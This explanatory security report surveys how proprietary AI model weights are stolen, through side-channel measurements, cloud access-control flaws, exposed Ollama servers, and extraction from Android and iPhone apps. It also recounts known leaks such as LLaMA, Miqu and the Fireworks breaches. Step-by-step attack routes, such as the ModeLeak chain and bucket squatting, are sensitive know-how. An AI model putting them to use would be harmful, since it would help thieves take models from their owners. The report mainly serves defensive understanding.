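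Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna one metre from a desktop GPU, behind glass, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with over a billion parameters. They collected 2 million recordings and tried to find three individual weights, assuming they already knew the seven weights before each one. Out of 5,106 possible values, the method ranked the correct one first for one weight and close to the top for the other two. They say that this is not yet a practical attack and that metal shielding would prevent it. They suggest adapters as a smaller target, but even an adapter usually has hundreds of thousands of weights.

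Recovering a whole model is much harder than recovering its first layer. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker whose measurements contain no noise. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to find the key of AES, a standard encryption method. The table shows how many recordings the attacker needed to make a working copy of an image classifier.

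| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

The number grew exponentially with the number of layers, but the total number of weights made little difference. The computing for the failed attack on ResNet-18 cost more than $5,000.

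Weights in the later layers are harder to recover because a trained classifier gradually discards the differences between its inputs. Many inputs produce similar numbers in those layers, which leaves the attacker less variation to match against. Rounding also hides information. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.0100 or 0.0101 to a running total of 10 gives the same stored result, and an attacker cannot distinguish them by measuring the total. Small errors matter less to a thief than to a cryptographer, since a model with slightly wrong weights usually works about as well. Even with 150,000 recordings, the attack did not recover every weight of the small classifier exactly, but 5,000 were enough to match its accuracy.

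Noise makes the attack far less effective. Qaiss and colleagues simulated it with a noise level chosen to reproduce BarraCUDA's results, which came from a model with random weights. When they gave the attacker the correct value of every earlier weight, as BarraCUDA had done, the attack got about 86% of the first layer right. They then switched to a trained model and made the attacker rely on its own earlier guesses. With more than 12 million recordings, the attack recovered 34% of the first layer's weights exactly and less than 2% of the second's. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from this kind of device. Mohammadi and colleagues credit NNLeak with extracting full models from an AI chip, but they don't say how large the models were.

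Power and electromagnetic measurements can reveal weights, but for now only those in a layer or so of a small network. Even that could help a thief, because in the simulations an attacker who had the early layers needed much less data to train the rest. Models that use whole numbers may be easier targets, since they avoid some of the rounding problems and have fewer possible values for each weight, but Qaiss and colleagues leave that question open. They expect current techniques to fail on large language models, which have around a hundred layers and 16-bit weights.

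### Timing on shared machines

Timing attacks use a program that runs on the same machine as the model and need no instruments, so they are more relevant to a cloud server with several customers than to a machine the thief owns. In Cache Telepathy, another attack in the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues, the attacker's program and the model share a processor and its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The program times its own memory reads. A fast read can mean the model has just used the same piece of library code, and the pattern of use reveals the dimensions of the matrices the model multiplies.

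Those dimensions reveal the layer settings. If a layer's filters form a matrix with 576 numbers per filter, and the layer has 64 input channels, each filter covers 576 ÷ 64 = 9 positions, so it must be 3 × 3. Cache Telepathy reduced the possible architectures of VGG-16 from 5.4 trillion to 16, and those of the deeper ResNet-50 from 6 × 10^46 to 512. Leaky DNN did something similar on a shared GPU by measuring delays when the GPU switched between users. Both attacks yield architecture and no weights. (DeepSteal, which exploits a fault in memory chips, does recover some bits of the weights from a shared machine.)

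Most of this research is on older kinds of model and simpler chips than those behind today's best-known AI products. Mohammadi and colleagues, who concentrated on work from 2020 to 2025, call transformers, the architecture behind current language models, "largely unexplored" in this respect. In *SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar counted papers on hardware theft of models and defences against it, and found that nearly two-thirds dealt with chips that do one calculation at a time. Commercial AI chips do thousands at once, which makes the effect of any single weight harder to isolate. Newer work on language models often has a goal other than stealing the model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), for example, is about extracting the model's answers and its users' prompts.

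### What each method needs

| Method | What it yields | Access and equipment | Time | Largest target shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe recording (*Hermes Attack*) | Architecture and all weights | Physical access; a protocol analyser | 5–17 minutes to rebuild, after long preparation | 15 million parameters |
| Memory images (Oygenblik and colleagues) | Architecture and all weights | Control of the operating system; software only | 74 seconds to 6 hours | 94.6 million parameters |
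| Memory addresses (Hua, Zhang and Suh) | A short list of architectures; weight-to-bias ratios | A view of the chip's memory traffic | Not given in the survey | AlexNet (about 60 million parameters) |
| Electromagnetic probe (BarraCUDA, *Kraken*) | Some weights, if the architecture is known | Physical access; a probe on the chip and a fast oscilloscope | Hours to days | One full layer of 288 weights in *Kraken* |
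| Antenna at one metre (*Kraken*) | Hints about single weights | Being nearby; an antenna and a radio receiver | 2 million recordings | Three weights of a billion-parameter model |
| Cache timing (Cache Telepathy) | A short list of architectures | A program on the same processor | Not given in the survey | ResNet-50 (about 26 million parameters) |

Copying the memory is the best method for a buyer who can break the software lock, because it requires no special equipment and gives a complete model. PCIe recording suits a buyer who can't break the lock but can open the case. Electromagnetic measurement is a last resort for a small model whose weights stay inside the chip, and it is of little use today for stealing a large language model.

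## How does faulty access control expose stored models?

Often the easiest way to copy a model is to request its file. Access control is supposed to stop such requests, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it, and some model servers have no access control.

### How a cloud system checks a request

Cloud companies keep large files in buckets, which are named storage areas with their own access rules. When a server needs a model, it sends the storage service a request that names the file and the action, in this case reading. The request also carries a token, which the cloud company issued after the server proved its identity. The service then works through a series of checks:

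1. It verifies that the token is genuine and has not expired.
2. It looks up the identity behind the token. This may be an employee or a service account, which is an account for a program.
3. It finds the policies that apply to this identity and this bucket. A policy is a rule about who may do what to which files. Administrators usually bundle permissions into roles, such as "model reader", and give each identity one or more roles.
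4. It combines the results:

request allowed = valid token + a policy that permits it + no policy that forbids it

The service decrypts and sends the file if a policy allows the request, and otherwise refuses. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends such role-based limits for model weights.

The storage service cannot detect why someone requests a file. It will send a model to a thief who holds a valid token, or to any stranger if a policy lets everyone read the bucket.

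### Access control among RAND's 38 attack methods

RAND groups 38 "attack vectors", or methods that could help someone steal model weights, into nine categories. It included a method if there was evidence or expert testimony that it had been used against real digital systems, or if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely.

| Category | Methods | Examples | Relation to access control |
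|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Exposed keys, cracked passwords, escalating privileges | Direct: the thief passes as someone with permission |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Code flaws and deliberate backdoors in the system that does the checking | Direct: the check gives the wrong answer |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure copies, less secure ways to log in | Direct: the check is missing or has the wrong rules |
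| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacks on software that lacks the latest fixes | Frequent: the code can use the permissions of the program it enters |
| AI-specific methods | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation | Mixed: distillation needs only permission to ask questions |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromised suppliers and outside code | Frequent: suppliers often have permissions of their own |
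| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates | Indirect: the insider's permission is real |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, side channels | Little: the thief sends the storage system no request |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Break-ins, tampering with hardware | Little: the thief goes to the machine |

Eleven of the 38 methods attack access control directly. RAND's experts disagreed much less about how feasible these were than about the feasibility of spying and physical attacks. Most of the cases below involve these eleven methods or flaws in machine-learning software.

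### Leaked keys

Developers sometimes paste an access token into a program while testing it, then publish the program with the token still inside. In *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lanyado (2023), of the security company Lasso Security, searched public code for tokens to Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share models. Lanyado then used a Hugging Face function to check whether each token was valid, who owned it and what it permitted. The search found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 10,000 private models. The tokens of 655 users also permitted changes, so an attacker could have replaced models as well as copied them.

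Hugging Face had retired an older type of token, but only its Python library rejected these tokens at login, and its servers still accepted them for reading. Lanyado altered the library's login function and downloaded a private Microsoft model. A check in software that runs on the attacker's computer offers no protection, because the attacker can remove it. Hugging Face has since closed this gap on its side. Many of the affected organisations revoked their tokens on the day Lanyado told them.

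Developers were still leaking keys in 2025. The *Exposure Report* by Wiz, a cloud security company, covers the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading private AI companies, except a few that don't use the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the companies covered, 65% had leaked at least one working secret. Wiz looked beyond the companies' main pages, at old versions of files, deleted copies of projects and employees' personal accounts. One company had leaked a secret despite having no public code projects and only 14 members on GitHub. Only some of the secrets gave access to models. The most serious of these was a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a project, which gave access to about 1,000 private models at an unnamed company. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no response, so some of the keys may have stayed valid after Wiz found them.

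### Roles with too many rights

An attacker who gets into one program can use all of that program's permissions. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes how this exposed models on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and deploying them. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company. In its scenario, the attacker starts with no access and ends with the company's models:

1. The attacker uploads a model with hidden code to a public website. A developer at the target company downloads it and deploys it on Vertex AI.
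2. When Vertex AI starts the model, the hidden code opens a connection to the attacker, who can now run commands inside the deployment.
3. The deployment runs under a service account, and the attacker obtains its token. Unit 42 tried to create, change and delete things with this account and failed, because it could only read.
4. The attacker uses the account to list the company's other deployments, including those on other groups of machines, and downloads the packaged software for each.
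5. The attacker lists the storage buckets behind the deployments and copies the model files.

The files included adapters for language models that the company had fine-tuned. Vertex AI's website had disabled the export button for such models, but the attacker could still copy the files by reading the bucket directly. The attacker did not have to guess a password or break any encryption, because the storage service checked each request and found a policy that allowed it. The mistake was to let one model's service account read every other model in the project, the workspace that holds a customer's files, machines and permissions. Read-only access is enough to steal a model, though administrators may think of it as safe.

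Unit 42 also found a shorter route. Anyone with permission to create a custom training job could run code under another Google service account. By default, that account could read and export all the storage in the project, even if the job's creator had no permission to see any of it.

Unit 42 carried out both attacks in its own test environment and does not estimate how many customers were exposed. Google fixed both flaws. In later work, Unit 42 showed that an AI agent on Vertex AI could be used to attack the customer's whole cloud environment, and Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses.

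### Storage open to the wrong people

A storage bucket's policy can let everyone on the internet read its files, or anyone logged in to the cloud provider. An administrator may choose the second option thinking it means "anyone in our company", but it includes everyone who has an account with the provider.

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes an attack that used that option. When a developer uploaded a model with Google's Python library for Vertex AI, the library first put it in a temporary bucket. If the developer had not chosen a bucket, the library built a name from the project's ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google's cloud, so an attacker who knew the ID, which is often public, could create the bucket first and open it to all logged-in users. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the model to the attacker's storage.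 No policy on the victim's own buckets could prevent this, because the model never reached them.

Hadad then used an automated program to replace the model with a malicious one 1.4 seconds after the upload, about a second before Google's system read the file. The model was stored in pickle, a common Python format that can carry instructions as well as data, so the replacement could run the attacker's code when the victim deployed it.

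The attack worked only in projects that had never used the default bucket in that region. Hadad tested versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library but does not say how many projects were vulnerable. Google added random characters to the bucket name in March 2026 and an ownership check in April. According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), the researchers who found the flaw saw no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

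### Model servers without a login

Ollama, which can download (pull) and upload (push) models, has no login. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the network. Anyone who can reach it can then see the names and sizes of its models and make it push one to an address they choose. Oligo's *More Models, More ProbLLMs* reported in 2024 that a single request is enough to steal a model this way.

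The security company Oligo found about 10,000 Ollama servers on the internet. It reported six flaws to Ollama's maintainers, who accepted four but disputed the open push command. The maintainers recommend putting a proxy in front of Ollama to filter requests. Oligo noted that two other serving programs, TorchServe and NVIDIA's Triton, at least keep management commands on a separate network port, so an administrator can block them without blocking questions to the model.

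An advisory published by GitLab classes the missing login in Ollama versions up to 0.12.3 as a critical vulnerability. In *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), LeakIX, which searches the internet for exposed systems, traces requests for a login back to October 2023 and says that Ollama's founder turned down a working version in September 2024. The maintainers argue that companies use many different login systems and that existing proxies already support them. LeakIX calls this position "negligence". Relying on a proxy is reasonable for a company with a security team, but many of Ollama's users are hobbyists or researchers who have never set one up. MongoDB, a database program, also used to run without a login by default. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 open MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and its makers later changed the defaults.

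Estimates of the number of open Ollama servers differ by a factor of more than 150. Several come from search engines that catalogue machines on the internet. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used one called FOFA. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the blogger insecurestack used another, Shodan, to repeat a search by the security company Cisco Talos. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) also gives a figure from Shodan. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* is based on repeated scans with the internet-mapping company Censys.

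| Source | Date or period | Ollama servers | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligo | 2024 | about 10,000 | Internet addresses at one time |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 | FOFA results |
| Cisco Talos, cited by insecurestack | September 2025 | 1,139 | Shodan results |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once |
| LeakIX | 2026 | 12,269 | Servers with no login |
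| insecurestack | April 2026 | over 25,000 | Shodan results, same search as Cisco Talos |
| Elzer and colleagues | 2026 | nearly 20,000 | Shodan results |

Much of the difference comes from how long each count ran. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its servers only once and only 13% more than 100 times. That 13% is about 23,000 servers, which is close to the Shodan results for 2026. A thief who scans the internet on a given day would therefore probably find about 10,000 to 25,000 open servers. The rise from 1,139 to over 25,000 in seven months is harder to interpret because, as insecurestack acknowledges, Shodan also became better at recognising Ollama.

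Other serving programs are exposed too. Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 services that anyone could reach across 15 kinds of software, including 6,077 servers running vLLM. Some may still require a password. The 15 did not include MLflow or other dedicated registries.

Possibly few of these servers hold anything worth stealing. According to SentinelLABS, the most common models are from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, whose weights anyone can download. But such a count may also include a company's private version of Llama under the same name. LeakIX says it found proprietary models that "represent months of training work", but doesn't say how many. It also describes the servers as cloud deployments rather than hobbyists' machines, though the four hosting companies it names account for only a third of them. In SentinelLABS's data, 56% of the servers were on the kind of network that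 serves homes and offices.

### Flaws in serving software

Programming errors can let a request reach files or memory that it shouldn't. A common error is path traversal, in which a program expects the name of a file in one folder, but an attacker sends a name containing instructions to move up to other folders. If the program doesn't check for this, it may read or write files anywhere on the machine.

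One of the flaws that Oligo reported in Ollama let an attacker learn which files existed on the server, but not read them, by sending made-up names to the push command. Ollama fixed this in version 0.1.46. Probllama, a flaw that Wiz disclosed in June 2024, was much more serious. The attacker told Ollama to pull a model from a malicious registry, which supplied a file name that led outside the model folder. Ollama wrote the attacker's file there, and the attacker could use it to run code with full control of the program's environment, including the models. Version 0.1.34, released in May 2024, fixed the flaw. In 2026, about 1,000 of the 12,269 open servers that LeakIX found, or 8%, were still running vulnerable versions. Requiring a login would have kept strangers from reaching the flaw on these servers, even without the update.

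Triton, a server that companies use to run models on a large scale, had a flaw in how it handled memory. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reports that an attacker could take over the server without logging in. A very large request caused an error, and the error message included the name of a private area of memory that Triton used to run Python models. Triton also let users share an area of memory with the server to avoid slow transfers, but it did not check whether the area a user named was their own. The attacker could therefore name the private area and read or change its contents.

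Wiz says the flaw could lead to complete control of the server and theft of its models, but it withheld the details of the last step and does not describe copying a model. It reported the flaw in May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.07, released in August. Wiz does not say how many servers were vulnerable.

### Weak separation on shared machines

Cloud companies run many customers' programs on the same equipment. They often put each program in a container, which uses features of the operating system to isolate it from the others. Wiz has reported two flaws in NVIDIA software that let a program escape from its container. On a shared machine, an escaped program might be able to read other customers' models.

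In Hadad's attack on Vertex AI, the victim deployed a malicious model whose code sent the attacker the token of the service account it ran under. Google ran the deployment in a separate project that it managed for the customer. The token gave read access to the storage buckets of other deployments in that project, where Hadad found a complete model with its trained weights. It also let the attacker list the names of the victim's database tables. An attacker with no account at the victim's company could therefore use one deployment to read the others. Hadad tested this only on Unit 42's own systems and did not show that one customer's token could open an unrelated customer's models.

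The service account had the same name as the one in *ModeLeak*, "custom-online-prediction". Google had fixed the flaws reported in 2024, but in 2026 an account with this name could again read other deployments' models. Both fixes that Hadad describes concern the upload, not the account's permissions. They stop this way of obtaining the token, but an attacker who obtained one another way might still be able to use it.

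### What attackers are known to have done

Security researchers did all the model copying described in these cases. Lanyado's download of a private Microsoft model is the strongest demonstration, because it used a real leaked token and the model belonged to someone else. Hadad and Unit 42 copied or read models in test environments, while Oligo and Wiz explained how the flaws they found could lead to theft. None of them reports that a criminal used these faults to take a model.

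Elzer and colleagues looked for real attackers by setting up four decoy Ollama servers, two with a cloud company in Germany and two at a university. The decoys gave convincing replies but had no model behind them. Over 84 days, from June to September 2026, they received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. The busiest address sent 63,690 requests, while the typical address sent two or three. About 65% of the addresses contacted just one decoy. Most of the traffic came from automated programs that looked for servers and listed their models.

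Elzer and colleagues also recorded visitors trying to run code, mine cryptocurrency, reach files by path traversal and misuse the commands that manage models. Those commands include pull, copy and delete as well as push, so misusing them is not necessarily attempted theft. The decoys advertised published models, such as versions of Llama and Mistral, which a thief could simply download. A real server with a secret model might attract more theft attempts, but its owner could easily miss them because Ollama does not log requests by default.

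## How well are models inside phone apps protected?

A photo app that finds faces offline needs its model's weights on the phone. Developers accept this because a local model responds quickly, keeps users' photos and messages on their devices, and saves server costs.

A phone's owner can read the weights more easily on Android than on an iPhone. An Android app comes as a compressed archive that anyone can unpack on a computer. To open an iPhone app, the owner can jailbreak the phone, which means removing Apple's restrictions on what its software may do.

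### The first large count

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of how apps protect their models. It covered 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant.

Their program, ModelXRay, unpacked each app and searched its code for the names of machine-learning software, such as TensorFlow. It then looked for model files by name and folder, ignoring any under 8 KB. To find out which files were encrypted, it measured their entropy, or how evenly a file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

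entropy = −Σ p(b) × log₂ p(b)

Here p(b) is the share of the file's bytes with the value b. Encryption makes all values about equally common, so each p(b) is close to 1/256 and the entropy is near its maximum of 8. Unencrypted models typically had entropy between 3.5 and 7.5. ModelXRay classified a file as encrypted if its entropy was above 7.99, unless the file was in a known compressed format, because compression also raises entropy.

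The search found 1,468 apps with models on the device, and 602 of them (41%) stored the models unprotected. Protection was least common on Google Play, where only 26% of these apps encrypted their models, compared with 59% in Tencent's store and 66% in 360's. Many of the Chinese apps used models from SenseTime, which sells face-recognition software. More than 79% of apps with SenseTime's software encrypted their models, but only around 20% of those with TensorFlow did. A company that sells models has an obvious reason to encrypt them, and its customers get the encryption with the product.

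The total is probably too low, because ModelXRay missed 30 of 219 apps that the researchers knew contained models. The 41% is harder to interpret, because some of these models may not have been secret, and Sun and colleagues did not separate them out. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which over 60% of the models in apps had a similar structure to published ones. A developer may have used such a model unchanged, or may have retrained it on private data, which would make the weights worth protecting.

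### Why an encrypted file can still be copied

An app normally has to decrypt its model before running it. Sun and colleagues built a second program, ModelXtractor, to copy the model at that point. They ran it on their own phones with a widely available tool for observing apps. In most cases, ModelXtractor copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them, when the model was complete and decrypted. It then checked the blocks for signs of known model formats or for a size that matched the encrypted file.

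One loan app encrypted its models twice. It used them to read ID cards and to check that a live person was in front of the camera. The ID-card models were in a 1.3 MB encrypted file. ModelXtractor found a block of the same size in memory, containing an archive of several separately encrypted files. One of these was 246 KB, and another memory block of exactly that size held its decrypted contents. The second layer of encryption made more work for the researchers but didn't stop them, because the app had to remove both layers to use the model.

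Sun and colleagues tried 82 apps, spending no more than two hours on each. They got the model to run in 29 apps and recovered it from 18 of those, or 62%. Many of the other apps required a local bank account or phone number before they would load the model. The 62% can't be generalized to all encrypted apps, because the researchers chose popular models when selecting the Chinese apps. But it does show that encryption often fails against an attacker with ordinary tools and a couple of hours.

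### Shared models and the cost of a theft

The models recovered from those 18 apps appeared in 347 apps in all, or 40% of the apps with encrypted models. One SenseTime model for detecting a live face was in 81 apps. A thief who wants a shared model can extract it from whichever app is easiest to run.

Some companies may have used models without paying for them or breaking any encryption. SenseTime's software checks a licence file before it decrypts a model, and developers shipped this file unprotected inside their apps. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence, including one licence shared by twelve companies.

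To estimate what a thief saves, Sun and colleagues looked first at licence fees. Face++, another seller of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline. They then estimated the cost of developing a model in a year:

5 engineers × $145,000 + $9,000 for labelling images + $38,040 for storage and computing = $772,040

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their financial analysis is subjective. Salaries make up 94% of the total, which falls to $337,040 with two engineers instead of five. The licence fee is a better guide because it is a price that a seller asked. They also say that losses could reach millions of dollars, but none of their itemised savings is that large. The owner's loss depends on how many customers switch to the thief's product, and the researchers had no data on that.

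Researchers contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. Two of the five said they had no practical way to protect their models.

### Has protection improved?

*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reran ModelXRay on about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards. The table compares its results with the earlier ones.

| Study | What it counted | Stored unprotected |
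|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 apps with models | 602 (41%) |
| Sun and colleagues | 6,522 models in those apps | 4,254 (65%) |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 models | 48.81% |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 3,000 models, after removing duplicates | 33.83% |

Nayan and colleagues consider their figures consistent with the earlier study. But they counted models, and the earlier figure for models was 65%, so the unprotected share seems to have fallen. This may only reflect a different mix of stores. Within their own data, the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023, though one would expect it to fall if developers had learned from the first study.

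They also tried ModelXtractor on ten encrypted models and recovered none of them completely. This reflects the tool's limits more than the strength of the protection. Some apps wouldn't run with it, others required a bank account or a foreign phone number, and it recognised few of the newer model formats. A later tool, DeMistify, automatically finds both a model and the code that an app uses to run it. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), DeMistify successfully ran 82.73% of the models.

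Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. *TZ-LLM* (2025) and *THEMIS* (2025) both say that most apps leave their models unprotected, but they cite the older studies. *THEMIS* also describes a program that marks a model's ownership by rewriting some of its weights. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program worked on 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%). A program that can rewrite a model's weights can generally read them too, so a thief could have copied most of these models. Some of the 327 may have been encrypted in a way that the program could undo.

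Decrypting a model takes too little time to explain why so many developers leave out encryption. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. They suspect that developers are put off because most protection tools work with only one company's products or one type of model. *THEMIS* attributes the lack of protection to a lack of knowledge about theft and how to prevent it, although there is plenty of research on the subject. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences addressed the theft of intellectual property.

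### Models on iPhones

Hu and colleagues found 1,883 models in 334 iPhone apps. The most common format was Apple's Core ML, whose weights they considered hard for outsiders to extract. But a thief could sometimes get the same weights from the app's Android version. Hu and colleagues matched 62 models that were in Core ML format on the iPhone but in a more open format on Android.

Core ML models now look easier to read. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, studied the models that Apple builds into its operating systems for tasks such as filtering text messages and listening for "Siri". They collected 1,137 model files and bundles, mostly from system software that anyone can download and from a jailbroken virtual iPhone. Of these, 368 had readable weights, though this count is uncertain because some files passed the test based on samples in which every number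 was the same. Agyemang and colleagues also converted 155 compiled models, which Apple's public tools could not open, into a form that those tools could load and run.

App developers use the same Core ML formats, so compiling a model does not by itself keep its weights secret. Apple offers developers encryption for Core ML models, but Agyemang and colleagues did not study how many apps use it. They sent Apple three reports, which covered a crash and two leaks of internal names but not the readable weights. Apple replied that none of the three issues crossed a security boundary.

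Someone who can read a model's weights can't always use the model. Apple's message filter for American English takes numbers as input, and Agyemang and colleagues could not find the component that converts text into those numbers. They had to invent a substitute, so their tests may not show how the real filter behaves.

### Language models on phones and in browsers

According to *FlexServe* (2026), developers increasingly build phone apps that contain small language models, such as versions of Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma. The original weights are public, so a thief would want only the changes a developer has made by training a model further for a task such as financial analysis.

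Browsers have the same problem. When a website runs a model on the visitor's computer, it has to send the model file there, and *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) points out that the visitor can find the file with the browser's own inspection tools. Google's Chrome can also download Gemini Nano, a small language model, and store it on the user's disk.

Little is known about how well developers protect language models in phone apps. The large surveys of models in Android apps ended before language models became common there, and the studies of Apple's software cover models built for single tasks. Huang and colleagues found that research on the security of phone models has focused on images and largely neglected language.

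### What the defences can and cannot do

The simplest defence is to encrypt the model and put the key in the app, but anyone who takes the app apart can look for the key. A developer can instead have a server send the key when the app starts. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes a related check, in which the app requests an authorisation token from the server. Relying on a server in this way stops someone who has only the app's files, and the server can refuse suspicious devices, but someone who runs the app normally can still copy the decrypted model from memory.

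A device-bound key has the same weakness. The phone's security hardware holds the key and will not release it to another phone, so the encrypted file is useless elsewhere. But the thief has the right phone and can wait for the app to decrypt the model. (Running the model inside a protected hardware area would close this gap, if the model fits.)

MMGuard, a research tool, ties a model to an app instead of a phone. It alters the model so that the model gives wrong answers without a key derived from the app's digital signature. In tests, MMGuard automatically protected 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to a model's start time. Huang and colleagues note that the phone still has to calculate the key and restore the weights, using code that the phone's owner can study and change.

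Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand but does not encrypt it. A program called ModelObfuscator renames layers, hides their parameters and adds extra layers that do not affect the answers. It slows the model by only about 1% but uses about 20% more memory. The altered model must still do the same calculation, so an attacker can watch it run and work out which parts matter. A later program, DynaMO, splits the information an attacker needs between pairs of operations, which cut the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%. Developers can also turn the model into program code so there is no model file to find, but researchers are working on ways to reverse this too.

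A thief may not need to understand an obfuscated model to use it, since it still gives the right answers. One developer of a malware detector tried to prevent such reuse by encrypting the list of more than a thousand app features that the model takes as input, though it left the weights readable. Sun and colleagues recovered the list when the app decrypted it.

Keeping part of the model on a server protects it better, because the phone never receives the missing weights. The phone runs some layers and sends the intermediate results to the server, which runs the others. The developer may need to withhold only a small part. NNSplitter keeps a few correct weights in protected hardware, and in one test, withholding 0.002% of the model's weights reduced the accuracy of the rest of the model to 10%. A thief with suitable data might still be able to retrain the missing part.

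This arrangement also loses much of the advantage of a local model. The app stops working offline, each answer waits for the network, and the developer must pay for servers. The intermediate results may also reveal something about the user's photo or message. It is often simpler to keep only the most valuable model on a server and run the others on the phone. In Sun and colleagues' collection, 182 apps already used both local and remote models.

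## Which proprietary models have been taken, and what could their owners do?

In the publicly known thefts of proprietary models, intruders got into a code repository and a company that ran models for other businesses, and people with legitimate copies passed them on. None of these thefts involved tapping a cable or opening a computer. Owners have rarely been able to undo such a leak, partly because the law on who owns a set of weights is unsettled.

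### Leaks from 2022 to mid-2026

NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and images, launched an image generator on October 3, 2022. Three days later, an intruder got into its GitHub account and other code repositories. More than 50 GB of files appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download files from one another's computers instead of a central server. NovelAI confirmed the break-in and described its loss as proprietary software and source code, but the torrent also contained the weights of the new image models. NovelAI had made these models by training Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, on anime-style drawings. The thief therefore gained only NovelAI's improvements, but customers were paying for those improvements. NovelAI stayed in business and later sold newer models.

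Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on February 24, 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. A week later, someone posted all four models on 4chan. Together they have about 118 billion parameters, which take up roughly 236 GB at 2 bytes each. The files apparently came from someone Meta had allowed to download them. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub but kept giving researchers access. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to criticise the company's safeguards. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

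In late January 2024, an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral sold only as an online service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, trained from Llama 2 for a few early customers, and blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of one of them. Someone had rounded the weights to make the files smaller, and Mensch said the leaked version was also watermarked. He suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider giving credit, but Mistral did not demand the model's removal.

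The people who leaked the Meta and Mistral models probably had permission to hold a copy. Access control can limit how many people have that permission, but once someone has the file on their own computer, the owner's system cannot stop them from uploading it.

In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's systems and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, and was still checking whether the intruder had accessed customer or partner data.

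### The Fireworks breaches of October 2026

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies, mainly models with published weights, and provides tools for training them further. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. A break-in at such a company can expose many owners' models.

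On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, security engineer Marc David (2026) summarises what the company and its customers disclosed. The intruder had read environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, in a limited number of customer accounts. Developers often keep keys and tokens in these variables. At first, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

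Fireworks revised its earlier statement on November 9, after an investigation with Unit 42, the research team behind *ModeLeak*. The intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Fireworks has not said how the intruder got the internal credentials.

Fireworks also disclosed a second intrusion. An outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines had a security incident on October 23. The next day, the intruder used that provider to reach Fireworks's development machines and ran an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the provider's breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

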